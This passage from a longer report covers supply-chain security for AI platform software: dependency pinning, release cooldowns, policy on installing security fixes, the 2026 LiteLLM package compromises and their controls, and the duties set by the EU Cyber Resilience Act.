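He et al. also simulated pinning further up the supply chain. Without intervention, an attack on one of the 1,000 most influential npm packages would affect an average of 1.93% of all npm downloads. If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their direct dependencies and checked every update, the average would fall by about 30%. It would fall by about 76% if those maintainers could pass their whole pinned tree on to users, which npm does not currently allow. Both results are upper limits because they assume that the maintainers review each update immediately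 and recognise every malicious one.

Python's installers must find one version of each package that meets every requirement, so pinning cannot create duplicate copies. He et al. expect pinning direct dependencies to have a small benefit in such systems, but version conflicts do more harm there because the installation may fail. Much of an AI platform's server software is written in Python, so the 498-package threshold matters mainly for its web front end.

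Full lock files avoid the problem in both languages because they pin transitive dependencies too. He and colleagues recommend them for applications, although only 44% of the GitHub repositories they sampled had one. A lock file protects only the application that holds it, since a library's lock file doesn't apply to the library's users. It also starts going out of date the day it is created, so somebody has to decide when to refresh it and which releases to accept.

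### How long malicious releases stay online

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026, including the compromise of LiteLLM, that used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting one day before updating would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time.

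No release with a known removal time stayed available for longer than 2.5 days, so a three-day wait would have worked as well as a seven-day wait in this sample.

How often a platform installs new releases also matters. The table assumes that an attack is equally likely to start at any moment and that the registry removes the release afterwards.

| When the platform takes new releases | Chance of installing one that is online for 3.1 hours | Chance if it is online for 2.5 days |
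|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 100% | 100% |
| Once a day | 13% | 100% |
| Once a week | 2% | 36% |
| Once a week, with a three-day cooldown | 0% | 0% |

A build pipeline without a lock file may install packages many times a day, which puts it near the top row. A lock file refreshed once a week removes most of the risk from the shortest attacks, so the cooldown is more useful against attacks that last a day or two.

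Other counts are less favourable. *package managers need to cool down* (2026), a survey of the available tools, cites an analysis by William Woodruff in which eight of ten attacks had a window of less than a week. Malicious releases can last far longer, and research from 2020 quoted by He and colleagues gives an average of 209 days, which probably reflects obscure packages that few people were watching. The attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed mostly hit popular packages, so a component with a few hundred users may need a longer wait. These counts also leave out attacks that nobody has discovered.

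A cooldown would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for about a month. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, compromised build systems or sabotage by a maintainer.

### Which delays projects choose

Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates as pull requests, gained an optional cooldown in July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,462 of the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. By the end of April 2026, 135 of these (9%) had adopted a cooldown.

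A repository can use several package systems, such as npm and pip, and set a delay for each. Of the 244 general delays in the sample, 64% were seven days, and the rest ranged from two to 42 days. Very few projects set different delays for major and minor updates. Five projects exempted particular dependencies, for example because they trusted their own organisation's packages or needed quick updates to cryptographic libraries.

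The popularity of seven days is weak evidence that it is the best choice. Of the 75 projects that gave security as their only reason, 43 had responded to a warning from an automated checker such as zizmor. By default, zizmor flags any delay shorter than seven days, so many projects may have chosen seven days just to stop the warning. Tanaka and colleagues did not measure whether the projects with cooldowns avoided any attacks.

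No repository in the study permanently removed its cooldown. Three, all owned by Homebrew, removed it while investigating why updates had stopped arriving, and later restored it.

### If everybody waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that a team that waits to update is relying on someone else to find the harmful code. If everyone waited a week, the first victims might just appear a week later.

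Even if every user waited before installing new releases, some attacks would still be discovered during the wait. Security companies and researchers scan releases as they appear, and a maintainer may notice a release they did not publish. But users do find some attacks, as they did with Ultralytics, and a universal wait would probably have delayed their reports.

Datadog warns that attackers may adapt by programming harmful code to stay inactive until typical cooldowns have passed. Code that does nothing during installation is harder to detect, so cooldowns may work less well as they become more common.

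An operator can reduce the free-riding by checking some new releases itself. It can install them on the day they appear on a test machine that has no real credentials or data, and wait before updating the production platform. If a package suddenly contacts an unfamiliar address, the operator can report it to the registry. This takes some computing time and staff attention, and is probably realistic only for larger organisations.

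### A malicious release or an exploited flaw

Waiting a few days to install an ordinary release usually makes sense because installing it sooner has little security benefit. Robinson and colleagues found a median of about 71 months between the first release of a vulnerable npm version and the publication of its flaw, so another week's delay is short by comparison.

Waiting becomes riskier once the flaw is public. In the PHP case, demonstration attacks were circulating widely on the day the fix came out. Not every flaw attracts attackers that quickly, and many are too hard to exploit to attract any, but an operator cannot count on having a week to install the fix.

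Suppose one release in 1,000 is malicious, which is almost certainly too pessimistic for established packages. The operator can install a release within a few hours or wait seven days. In the second row of the table, the release fixes a flaw in a gateway exposed to the internet. Attackers start using the flaw one day after the advisory, and each day after that there is a 5% chance that they hit this platform.

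| Release | Chance of harm if installed within hours | Chance of harm after seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | 0.1% | About 0.002% |
| Fix for the exposed flaw | 0.1% | About 26% |

The 0.002% figure holds if one malicious release in 41 outlasts the wait, as in Santos-Grueiro's sample. The 26% figure is 1 − 0.95^6, which applies a 5% daily risk to the six days when attackers are active and the gateway has no fix.

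The 5% is invented, but the decision doesn't depend much on it. Installing the fix at once is safer if the daily chance of attack is higher than about 1 in 6,000. If a malicious release is ten times as harmful as an exploited flaw, the threshold rises to about 1 in 600. The daily chance of attack on an exposed gateway with a publicly known flaw could easily be higher than that. For a flaw in a function that the platform never calls, the daily chance is close to zero, so waiting is better.

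These results suggest a simple rule:

- **Ordinary release:** wait at least three days, or seven if the package has few users.
- **Fix for a flaw that outsiders can reach:** install it immediately.
- **Fix for a flaw they can't reach:** include it in the next weekly update.

An attacker could label a malicious release as an urgent security fix, so an exemption from the waiting period should depend on an advisory from a vulnerability database, not on the release notes. The operator should install the version that the advisory names. If the advisory lists 2.4.1 as fixed and 2.4.3 appeared an hour ago, installing 2.4.1 fixes the flaw without the risk of an untested release.

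Under this rule, an operator will wait to install a release that fixes a flaw without announcing it, because the release looks ordinary. Attackers may already be studying the fix during that time. This is a reason to prefer a three-day wait to a seven-day one for exposed components, especially since the longer wait would have stopped no additional releases in Santos-Grueiro's sample.

### How current tools treat security fixes

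Tools that propose updates can check advisories and treat security fixes differently. Most package managers check only the release date, so the operator has to make exceptions for security fixes.

| Tool | Cooldown | Security fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | Three days by default since July 2026 | Proposed immediately |
| npm | Optional | The operator can exempt a package |
| pnpm, an alternative to npm | One day by default since version 11 | The operator can exempt a package |
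| uv | Optional | The operator can set a different date limit for a package |
| pip, Python's standard installer | Optional | The operator can leave the option out for one installation |

GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) confirms that the default delay applies only to version updates. A cooldown in the package manager could still block a security fix that Dependabot proposes. For security updates, Dependabot therefore switches off the cooldown in pnpm and newer versions of Yarn, both JavaScript package managers. Operators who use other tools should test whether a cooldown blocks security fixes, using an old advisory, before an urgent one arrives. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, has a neater solution. It lifts the cooldown automatically if the installed version has an advisory.

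Some cooldowns are less strict than they look. By default, pnpm allows a release that is still within the delay if no older one fits the required range, and it becomes strict only when the operator sets the delay explicitly. Dependabot measures the age of a GitHub build step from the date its code changed, so a step whose code is 100 days old can pass a seven-day cooldown even if its developers released it yesterday.

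Other protective rules can also delay fixes. pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release if the registry has weaker evidence of its origin than it has for an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages, and 16 failed to install. Fourteen of those failures were caused by semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for users of an older version.

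Many projects have exempted semver from the rule, but exempting one exact version is safer than exempting a whole package. The maintainers of axios, a popular package for making web requests, published version 0.30.3 by hand, and the attacker published 0.30.4. A project that exempted all of axios to get 0.30.3 would also have let in 0.30.4.

### Why fixes arrive late

Cooldowns do not cause most delays. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined how Java projects respond to flaws in their dependencies. In the 445 cases where a project opened a pull request or issue after the flaw became public, the median delay before opening it was 105 days. Only three projects started within a day. Once someone had opened the request, the code change followed within a day in every case.

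Most of the delay in these projects came before anyone started the update. The sample covers only projects that eventually responded, so it understates the problem. The study also found that projects using Dependabot adopted fixed releases faster, particularly if they had turned on routine version updates as well as security alerts. Better-run projects may be more likely to use Dependabot, which could explain the difference, but the tool does address the delay in starting by opening the pull request automatically.

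OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. The high volume of updates concerned 83% of practitioners, and only 44% felt prepared for it. In 60% of the organisations and projects, AI coding tools had increased the number of outside dependencies.

The most common reason for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). Among teams with a dedicated security team or role for AI threats, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of other teams. This correlation doesn't show that the dedicated team or role caused the difference, since those teams may also have more money. The article's writer runs ActiveState, which helped sponsor the research.

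Developers sometimes fail to follow semantic versioning, so even a bug-fix release can introduce breaking changes. The risk grows with the gap between versions. If a team has not updated its agent framework for a year, a one-line security fix may be available only in a release that also renames half the functions the platform uses. The team then has to do a year's worth of migration during an emergency, when regular updates would have spread out the work.

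An inference server depends on a particular version of PyTorch, which is built for a particular version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics processors. That version of CUDA requires a sufficiently recent driver. A fix in the server may therefore require a new PyTorch, a new CUDA and a new driver, and updating the driver can interrupt everything else on the machine. Tests on machines without a graphics processor won't reveal version conflicts, so the operator needs at least one test machine with the same type of graphics processor and the same driver as production. The operator should check the speed and the model's answers as well as whether the server starts.

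Sometimes maintainers merge a fix into the main branch but leave it out of the version that people install. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, calls these omissions backport gaps. He searched for them in well-known open-source projects and says he got thousands of results. These are raw results that may not all be exploitable flaws, and Nisimi has a professional interest in the problem.

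The cause he describes fits small teams well. Someone has to copy the fix by hand into each version the project still supports, and often only the maintainers know which versions those are. Small teams concentrate on features and rarely automate this work. Some create a label for changes that need copying and then forget to use it. The public code change often names the advisory, so an attacker can search the project's history to find supported versions that lack the fix.

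An operator can check whether the installed release contains an important fix by looking in its source for the code change listed in the advisory. If the change is missing, the operator can ask the maintainers for a release that includes it, switch off the affected feature, or build the component from the corrected source. Building from source protects the platform sooner than waiting for a release, but the operator then has to maintain that build until an official release replaces it.

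Teams install updates more readily if they have a tested way to undo them. Often they can do this by restoring the old lock file and container. It is harder if the new version of a gateway or web front end has changed the structure of its database, because the old version may be unable to read it. The operator should check this beforehand by rehearsing the rollback on a copy of the data. Rolling back also reopens the flaw that the update fixed, so the operator needs another protection ready, such as blocking the affected address at the proxy.

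### A weekly routine

A fixed weekly update keeps installed versions close to the latest ones and limits the chance of installing a short-lived malicious release. With a three-day cooldown, a new release reaches the platform between three and ten days after publication.

1. The update tool gathers all releases that are at least three days old into one pull request for each service. It waits seven days for packages with few users.
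2. A named person reads the changes to the lock file. New packages deserve the most attention.
3. The pipeline runs the tests, including one conversation through the whole platform and one run on a machine with a graphics processor.
4. The operator sends a small share of requests to the new version for a day before replacing the old one.
5. If an update fails, the person records why and sets a date to try again. Leaving the package pinned without a date is how a year-long gap begins.

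Once a month, the operator also returns one service to its previous version to check that this still works.

### An emergency routine

The emergency clock starts when the advisory appears.

1. The person on duty searches the saved SBOMs for the affected version and checks whether outsiders can reach the flaw.
2. If they can, the operator immediately restricts access or turns off the affected feature. This buys time for testing.
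3. The operator updates only the affected package, to the version named in the advisory, and leaves the rest of the lock file alone. He and colleagues warn that lock files are awkward to update selectively, so the team should practise this beforehand.
4. The pipeline runs a short set of tests that covers signing in, one model call and one file upload. The full tests can follow after the fix is live.
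5. The operator confirms the version on the running servers. A merged pull request does not prove that every machine has restarted with the new code.

If a release is malicious, the operator needs to stop all builds, return to the last clean version and replace every credential that the component could read. Installing a newer version removes the harmful code but does not stop an attacker from using stolen keys.

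The targets below are starting points that a team can adjust. The 24-hour limit comes from the earlier example, in which attacks began a day after disclosure.

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Builds that install from a lock file with hashes | 100% |
| Ordinary releases installed before the cooldown ends | None |
| Direct dependencies more than 30 days behind the newest eligible release | Under 10% |
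| Time from advisory to knowing whether the platform is affected | 4 hours |
| Time from advisory to a fix or a block, if outsiders can reach the flaw | 24 hours |
| Time to fix other flaws with an available release | 14 days |
| Time to return a service to its previous version | 30 minutes |

A four-hour target requires someone to be on duty at night and at weekends. A small organisation that can't staff those hours can configure the proxy to restrict access automatically when a critical advisory matches its SBOM, though false alarms will sometimes interrupt the service. It can also keep the component off the public internet, which gives it more time to install each fix.

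## Protecting the path from source code to published package

Even with a good update routine, an operator can't be sure what a release contains. Users install the files that someone uploaded to the registry, and those files can differ from the code on GitHub. The xz Utils attack relied on this kind of difference. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), on Mozilla.ai's blog, makes the same point about the model gateway LiteLLM, which attackers compromised twice in 2026.

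The build pipeline packs a project's code into files and uploads them to PyPI, which accepts them if the credential is valid for that project. PyPI does not check that the files match the repository, so an attacker can alter the package after code review, or bypass the pipeline and upload different files.

A reviewer can unpack the published files and compare them with the matching version in the repository. LiteLLM's developers did this for 20 earlier PyPI releases after the first attack, and all 20 matched. The comparison is fairly easy for a package written entirely in Python. For compiled code, the reviewer has to rebuild the package and check that the result is identical, but many projects do not support reproducible builds. Few operators have time to check every dependency at every update, so operators mostly rely on each project to protect its own path from source to package.

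### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

In late February 2026, attackers stole an access token from the Trivy project, Aqua Security's open-source tool for scanning software for known vulnerabilities. Akamai (2026) traces the theft to a misconfigured build workflow that used GitHub's pull_request_target trigger. This trigger can give a stranger's pull request access to a project's credentials, and PyPI's staff advise projects to avoid it.

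On 19 March the attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), they also changed 75 of the 76 version tags on the ready-made GitHub build step that runs Trivy. A project can move a tag to different code, so a pipeline that asked for an old, trusted tag got the harmful code.

LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy to check its own software. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* shows that a script installed the newest Trivy release on every run without checking the file's hash. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026) instead attributes the compromise to the altered GitHub build step. JFrog's explanation fits better with *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), in which Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say that the whole pipeline was on CircleCI, a different build service.

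LiteLLM ran Trivy in the same environment as the steps that published its releases, and stored its PyPI publishing credentials there as environment variables. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read them. A scanner needs access to the code but not to publishing credentials.

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Both versions contained code that stole credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers seem to have bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the files directly. Endor Labs found that the harmful code was not in the GitHub repository, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. Reviewing the source code there would therefore not have revealed it.

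LiteLLM's advisory suggested that the attackers had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a stolen API token, a long-lived secret that lets a program upload without logging in. PyPI has required a second login step from everyone who publishes since the start of 2024, but that step doesn't stop an attacker who already has a token.

A fault in the harmful code exposed the attack. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a user named McMahon found that a computer had run out of memory because of the newly installed package. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for much longer. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), which published McMahon's findings, records that hundreds of bots flooded the GitHub discussion and that the project owner's account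 closed it as "not planned". FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled that account too.

Three days later TeamPCP published malicious versions of Telnyx, a telephony package. PyPI's staff describe a cycle in which attackers steal credentials from one package's users and use those credentials to compromise the next package. Datadog Security Labs traces the campaign through Trivy, npm and the security company Checkmarx to PyPI.

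### Exposure time and downloads

LiteLLM's advisory says the versions were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI reports that 2 hours 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, when it blocked installation. NHS Digital (2026) gives a window of 10:39 to 13:38 UTC, almost three hours.

The 40-minute figure is almost certainly wrong, because PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI's figure is probably the best, since PyPI runs the registry and has its logs. None of the sources explains the remaining 27-minute gap between PyPI's figure and NHS Digital's, but the two could have measured from different uploads.

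Operators checking whether they installed a bad version should search a longer period. LiteLLM tells them to check from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, and PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00. A company that keeps its own copies of packages should also check those, since deleting a file from PyPI does not delete the copies.

Red Sky Alliance reports about 3.4 million LiteLLM downloads a day, or about 425,000 every three hours if they were spread evenly. PyPI counted just over 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions. Many installations specified an older version, which would explain the smaller number.

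PyPI used its count to estimate that 40–50% of users accept new releases automatically. At about 1,700 installations a minute, LiteLLM would normally have had around 258,000 during the exposure. Installations of the malicious versions equaled about 46% of that number, which is consistent with the estimate. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because its build used fixed versions of its dependencies.

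The number of times a malicious package was downloaded can differ from the number of machines it infected. The download count can be too high, because one build machine may download a package dozens of times a day and security companies download new releases to examine them. It can also be too low, because a company may download a file once and install it on hundreds of machines.

Later estimates of the damage are also hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 company domains. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) adds a figure of 434,000 software pipelines, but an AI system wrote that summary. A company's domain in the archive suggests that some of its data leaked, but does not show that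 attackers got into its systems.

### Controls for each link

Dholakia and Jaff name three contributing causes: the shared environment, the permanent credentials and the unpinned scanner. Fixing any one would probably have stopped this attack. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Link in the March attack | Control | Cost to a team of two |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline installed the newest Trivy | Fix the version and hash of every build tool | A few hours, then regular updates |
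| Trivy ran beside the publishing credentials | Separate jobs for scanning and publishing | About a day to rearrange the pipeline |
| The stolen token still worked on 24 March | Trusted publishing | An hour or two, or more if the project has to change build service |
| One credential was enough to publish | A second person approves each release | Both people have to be available |
| Users could not tell that the upload had bypassed the pipeline | Signed provenance, a record of how and where the package was built | Little, if the build service creates it |
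| The malicious versions stayed online | Registry quarantine | No routine work |

If the project had pinned Trivy to a specific version, its pipeline would have kept using an older, clean release. The pin has to be an identifier that nobody can move. An attacker can move a tag, as happened with Trivy, so PyPI's staff recommend pinning GitHub build steps to a commit hash. Someone still has to update the pinned tools, and a cooldown makes sense for these updates too.

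If scanning and publishing had run in separate jobs, the harmful version of Trivy would have had no access to publishing credentials. With this separation, each job gets only the credentials it needs, so jobs that scan and test the code get none for publishing. The publishing job uploads the finished files and runs as little else as possible. This doesn't protect the build itself, because a harmful tool in the job that packs the files could alter the package without stealing any credentials.

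### Publishing without a permanent credential

Trusted publishing replaces the permanent token with a temporary one:

1. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository and which workflow file may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed statement that names the repository and the workflow.
3. The workflow sends the statement to PyPI, which checks the signature and compares the names.
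4. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token that expires within minutes.

With trusted publishing, LiteLLM would have had no permanent PyPI token for Trivy to steal. But a harmful tool inside the publishing job could still request a temporary token, so the project should also separate publishing from its other jobs. The maintainer also has to delete the old tokens, because they keep working after the switch.

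PyPI supports trusted publishing from GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. LiteLLM was using CircleCI, so it had to move its publishing to GitHub. For a small project already on one of the four services, trusted publishing probably gives the most protection for the least work. It also removes the work of storing and replacing tokens.

### What LiteLLM changed after March

Within three days the company had replaced its credentials, pinned its GitHub build steps and deleted about 6,000 old branches that attackers might have abused. It hired Google's Mandiant to investigate and Veria Labs to review the software. It also advertised for a pipeline engineer and an application security engineer. Most two-person projects could not afford any of this outside help.

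LiteLLM stopped publishing for a week and rebuilt its pipeline. LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* describes the first release from the new pipeline. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* reports that tests and scans ran in isolated environments and that a separate repository handled releases. The company adopted trusted publishing, signed its container images and prevented anyone from changing the image behind a version tag. It later started paying researchers who reported weaknesses in its supply chain.

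These changes address all three causes that Dholakia and Jaff identified. Seven months later another attacker got around them.

### The second attack on LiteLLM

On 27 May someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository that contained the master key to an installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental product. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's root-cause analysis.

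The platform proposed code changes using a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had unrestricted permissions. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to extract this token and gained control over every LiteLLM repository. They then ran build workflows that exposed the tokens of two more engineers. Help Net Security's earlier article describes a theft from log files, but LiteLLM (2026) has since said that some of its first updates were wrong.

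After March, only an account tied to one laptop could approve a LiteLLM release. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes the company's reason as a "temporary push for more frequent releases". On 21 October, the attacker started the malicious release 1.107.0 with one stolen token and approved it with another.

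PyPI quarantined the release after about 1 hour 40 minutes. Wiz, citing public download statistics, put its downloads at about 49,000. Help Net Security reports 23 million LiteLLM downloads a week, which would normally mean about 230,000 in that time. About 21% of installations therefore took the new version, compared with about 46% in March. More users may have pinned their versions or adopted cooldowns, but the comparison is weak because the figures come from different sources.

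This time the official container images were malicious too. The labels for the latest and stable versions pointed to a malicious image, so an operator who used either label instead of an exact version could have received it. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Waiting until the next working day to replace exposed keys may be too late.

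### Approval by a second person

PyPI can require a GitHub approval step before it accepts a release from a trusted publisher. An approval step helps only if the pipeline is the only way to publish, so a project needs trusted publishing first. The step would not have stopped the March attack by itself, because the attackers never used the pipeline.

In October the pipeline required two accounts, and the attacker had both. The earlier calculation for a team of five assumed that each theft was independent, but at LiteLLM one owner's token led to the other two.

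An approval is stronger if it requires something that a stolen token can't provide. The laptop rule worked this way, and it would probably have stopped the October release if LiteLLM had kept it. But someone who controls the organisation can change its rules. The German trade magazine *IT-Administrator* reports that the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protection on a branch. A project should therefore keep owner accounts out of automated tools.

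A team of two also needs a way to publish urgent fixes when one person is away. It could leave an emergency hardware key with someone it trusts outside the project, or let one person approve their own release with a hardware key. Self-approval removes the second person's review but still stops someone who has only stolen a token. LiteLLM relaxed the rule because it wanted to publish more often, which suggests that a team should decide on its exception in advance.

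### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets users check that a file comes from whoever controls a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. Provenance adds a signed record of how the file was built, usually including the repository, the code version and the build workflow.

Many projects sign with Sigstore, a free service. In the older method, the project stores a signing key, and anyone who steals it can sign files until users stop accepting that key. With Sigstore's keyless method, the pipeline proves its identity much as it does for trusted publishing and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, so the project can look for signatures it did not make.

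The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework ranks how much users can rely on a build record. It has three build levels above level 0, which requires nothing.

| Level | Requirement | Effect on an attacker with only the March token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project provides a record of the build | The attacker could write a false one |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | The attacker could not produce a valid record on their own computer |
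| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from build steps | A harmful tool such as Trivy could not forge the record from inside the pipeline either |

At level 2 or 3, a user who required a valid record from LiteLLM's pipeline would have rejected both March versions. Users benefit from this only if they check for the record, and a missing one stands out only if earlier releases had one. PyPI publishes signed records of origin, called attestations, for releases made through trusted publishing, but LiteLLM had not yet adopted trusted publishing in March.

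Provenance shows where a package came from, but not whether it is safe. In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. A user who checked only that the signature was genuine would have accepted it.

The build record showed that the pipeline had fetched its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, while the real one is BerriAI/litellm. A person could easily miss the extra hyphen, but a program that compares the recorded name with the expected one would have rejected the image. Operators who verify provenance should therefore specify the exact repository and workflow they expect. This check would still fail if the attacker merged the harmful code into the real repository.

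LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days after the October attack and switched to keyless signing in November. Keyless signing leaves no stored key to steal, but it would not have blocked the October release, because the real workflow would still have received a certificate. The company also said it was cancelling every token in its internal systems, which addresses the cause more directly.

LiteLLM (2026) has also announced a private registry that will give the organisations using it fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before the public gets them. Everyone who installs from PyPI will have to wait longer, and the company has not said how much longer. Customers on its existing private release channel escaped the October attack.

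### Quarantine by the registry

Quarantine stops new installations while PyPI investigates, but it cannot prevent an attack and depends on someone noticing the problem. In March, PyPI acted 1 hour 12 minutes after the first report. If the downloads were spread evenly, about 62,000 of the 119,000 happened before that report, so even an instant response would have prevented only about half of them.

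PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies on outside researchers to scan them. It gives more weight to reports from people with a good record, and enough of these reports trigger an automatic quarantine. Telnyx was quarantined this way 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, which was slower than the manual response for LiteLLM. PyPI does not explain the difference in its account, but Telnyx may have had fewer users to report it.

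PyPI also has no control over other registries. In October, some of LiteLLM's malicious container images remained available for about an hour after the PyPI quarantine.

A PyPI quarantine covers every version of a project, including clean ones. FutureSearch noted at 20:15 UTC on 24 March that PyPI had lifted its quarantine of LiteLLM, so builds that needed the package may have failed for hours. An operator can avoid such failures by keeping its own copies of the versions it has approved.

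### Checking what an AI package uses

No one seems to have published a count of how many AI packages use trusted publishing, separate their build jobs, require a second approver or provide signed provenance. LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted trusted publishing only after attackers had published under their names. Two cases are weak evidence about AI packages in general, but LiteLLM's shows that even a popular project can lack such protections. It is one of the most widely used AI packages, with around 95 million downloads a month at the time of the attack.

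An operator can check some of a component's publishing protections directly. PyPI's page for each file shows whether the project uploaded it through trusted publishing and whether it has an attestation. The workflow files in the repository show whether build steps use exact hashes and whether scanning and publishing share a job. Outsiders usually can't see who has to approve a release or which old tokens still work, so the operator has to ask the maintainers. It also helps to ask when they last replaced their credentials and whether they have ever finished replacing one that leaked.

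## Who is responsible for checking open-source components

Maintainers do not have to answer an operator's questions about their credentials or release rules. LibreChat's MIT licence and the Apache 2.0 licence of vLLM and SGLang let anyone use the software but disclaim any warranty. If a flaw in vLLM exposes a company's prompts, the company will usually have no claim against the developers.

The other parties can each assume that someone else has done the checking. PyPI and npm do not review code before they publish it. A company may choose a component because it is popular and assume that others have read its code. That company's customers see only the finished assistant and rarely get a list of its components, despite the US and EU mandates for SBOMs that Zorz mentions. The Atlantic Council also describes historic backlogs at the US public institutions that track vulnerabilities.

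### Do many users mean many reviewers?

In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". On this view, so many people read a popular program's code that one of them will spot any mistake.

Companies can use a library without reading its code, so a popular library could get less review than an obscure one if each company relies on the others to check it. As an invented example, suppose ten companies use a small library, and each independently has a 10% chance of reviewing it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Now suppose 10,000 companies use a popular library, and each is so confident in the others that its own independent chance of reviewing it is one in 100,000. The chance of at least one review is then about 10%.

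Users seem to be good at noticing when something has gone wrong, as they did with Ultralytics and LiteLLM. But accidental flaws often cause no symptoms that users would notice, and they can stay undisclosed for years. Even though OpenSSL was widely used, apparently no second developer joined it before Heartbleed.

AI tools let far more people search code for flaws, but those people often find the same ones. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux kernel, calling the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same tools kept reporting the same vulnerabilities. Yet a little-known loader may never have been checked with these tools.

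### What EU law requires of manufacturers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes some of this checking a legal duty. It covers hardware and software supplied on the EU market in the course of business. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A US company that sells into the EU counts too.

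Suppose a company sells a document-analysis program that customers install on their own servers, and it builds the program around an open-source loader. The company has these duties:

- **Due diligence.** Under Article 13(5), it must make sure that third-party components do not compromise the product's security. This includes free components that nobody sells.
- **Reporting and repair.** If it finds a vulnerability in the loader, Article 13(6) requires it to tell the maintainer and fix the problem in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must share that fix with the maintainer.
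- **Continuing support.** Under Article 13(8), it must handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including the loader, for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.
- **Records.** It must keep its technical documentation for at least ten years and produce an SBOM. Authorities can ask for both, but customers may still not see the SBOM.

According to the Act's preamble, manufacturers should carry out due diligence in one or more of four ways, depending on the risk. They can look for the CE marking, which indicates that a product conforms to EU rules. They can also check that the component gets regular security updates, search public databases for known vulnerabilities, or run additional security tests.

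None of the four checks necessarily involves reading the code. Most free components will have no CE marking, because their developers are not manufacturers under the Act. Update histories and databases cover only flaws that somebody has already found, so only additional tests are likely to reveal new ones. A scan might be enough for a small formatting library, but a gateway that holds every provider key presumably needs tests as well. This duty has not taken effect, so it is not yet clear how much the authorities will expect.

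The fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Client Alert* (2026).

Techzine reports a concern that the duty to share fixes could lead thousands of manufacturers to submit patches at once when a flaw appears in a widely used component, and that an attacker could slip a harmful patch in among them. But the legal text only requires manufacturers to share fixes they have developed, so those that install the maintainers' new release have nothing to submit. The concern is more serious for slow or understaffed projects, whose users are more likely to write their own fixes.

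### Stewards and unpaid maintainers

The EU Cyber Resilience Act has a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Some foundations and companies are stewards, but an individual cannot be one. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the non-binding guidance on these categories that the European Commission published in July 2026.

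| Person or organisation | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A contributor who does not control releases | No duties |
| An individual who publishes software for free and does not monetise it | No duties |
| Anyone who charges for the software itself | Manufacturer |
| An organisation that sustains a free project intended for commercial use | Steward |
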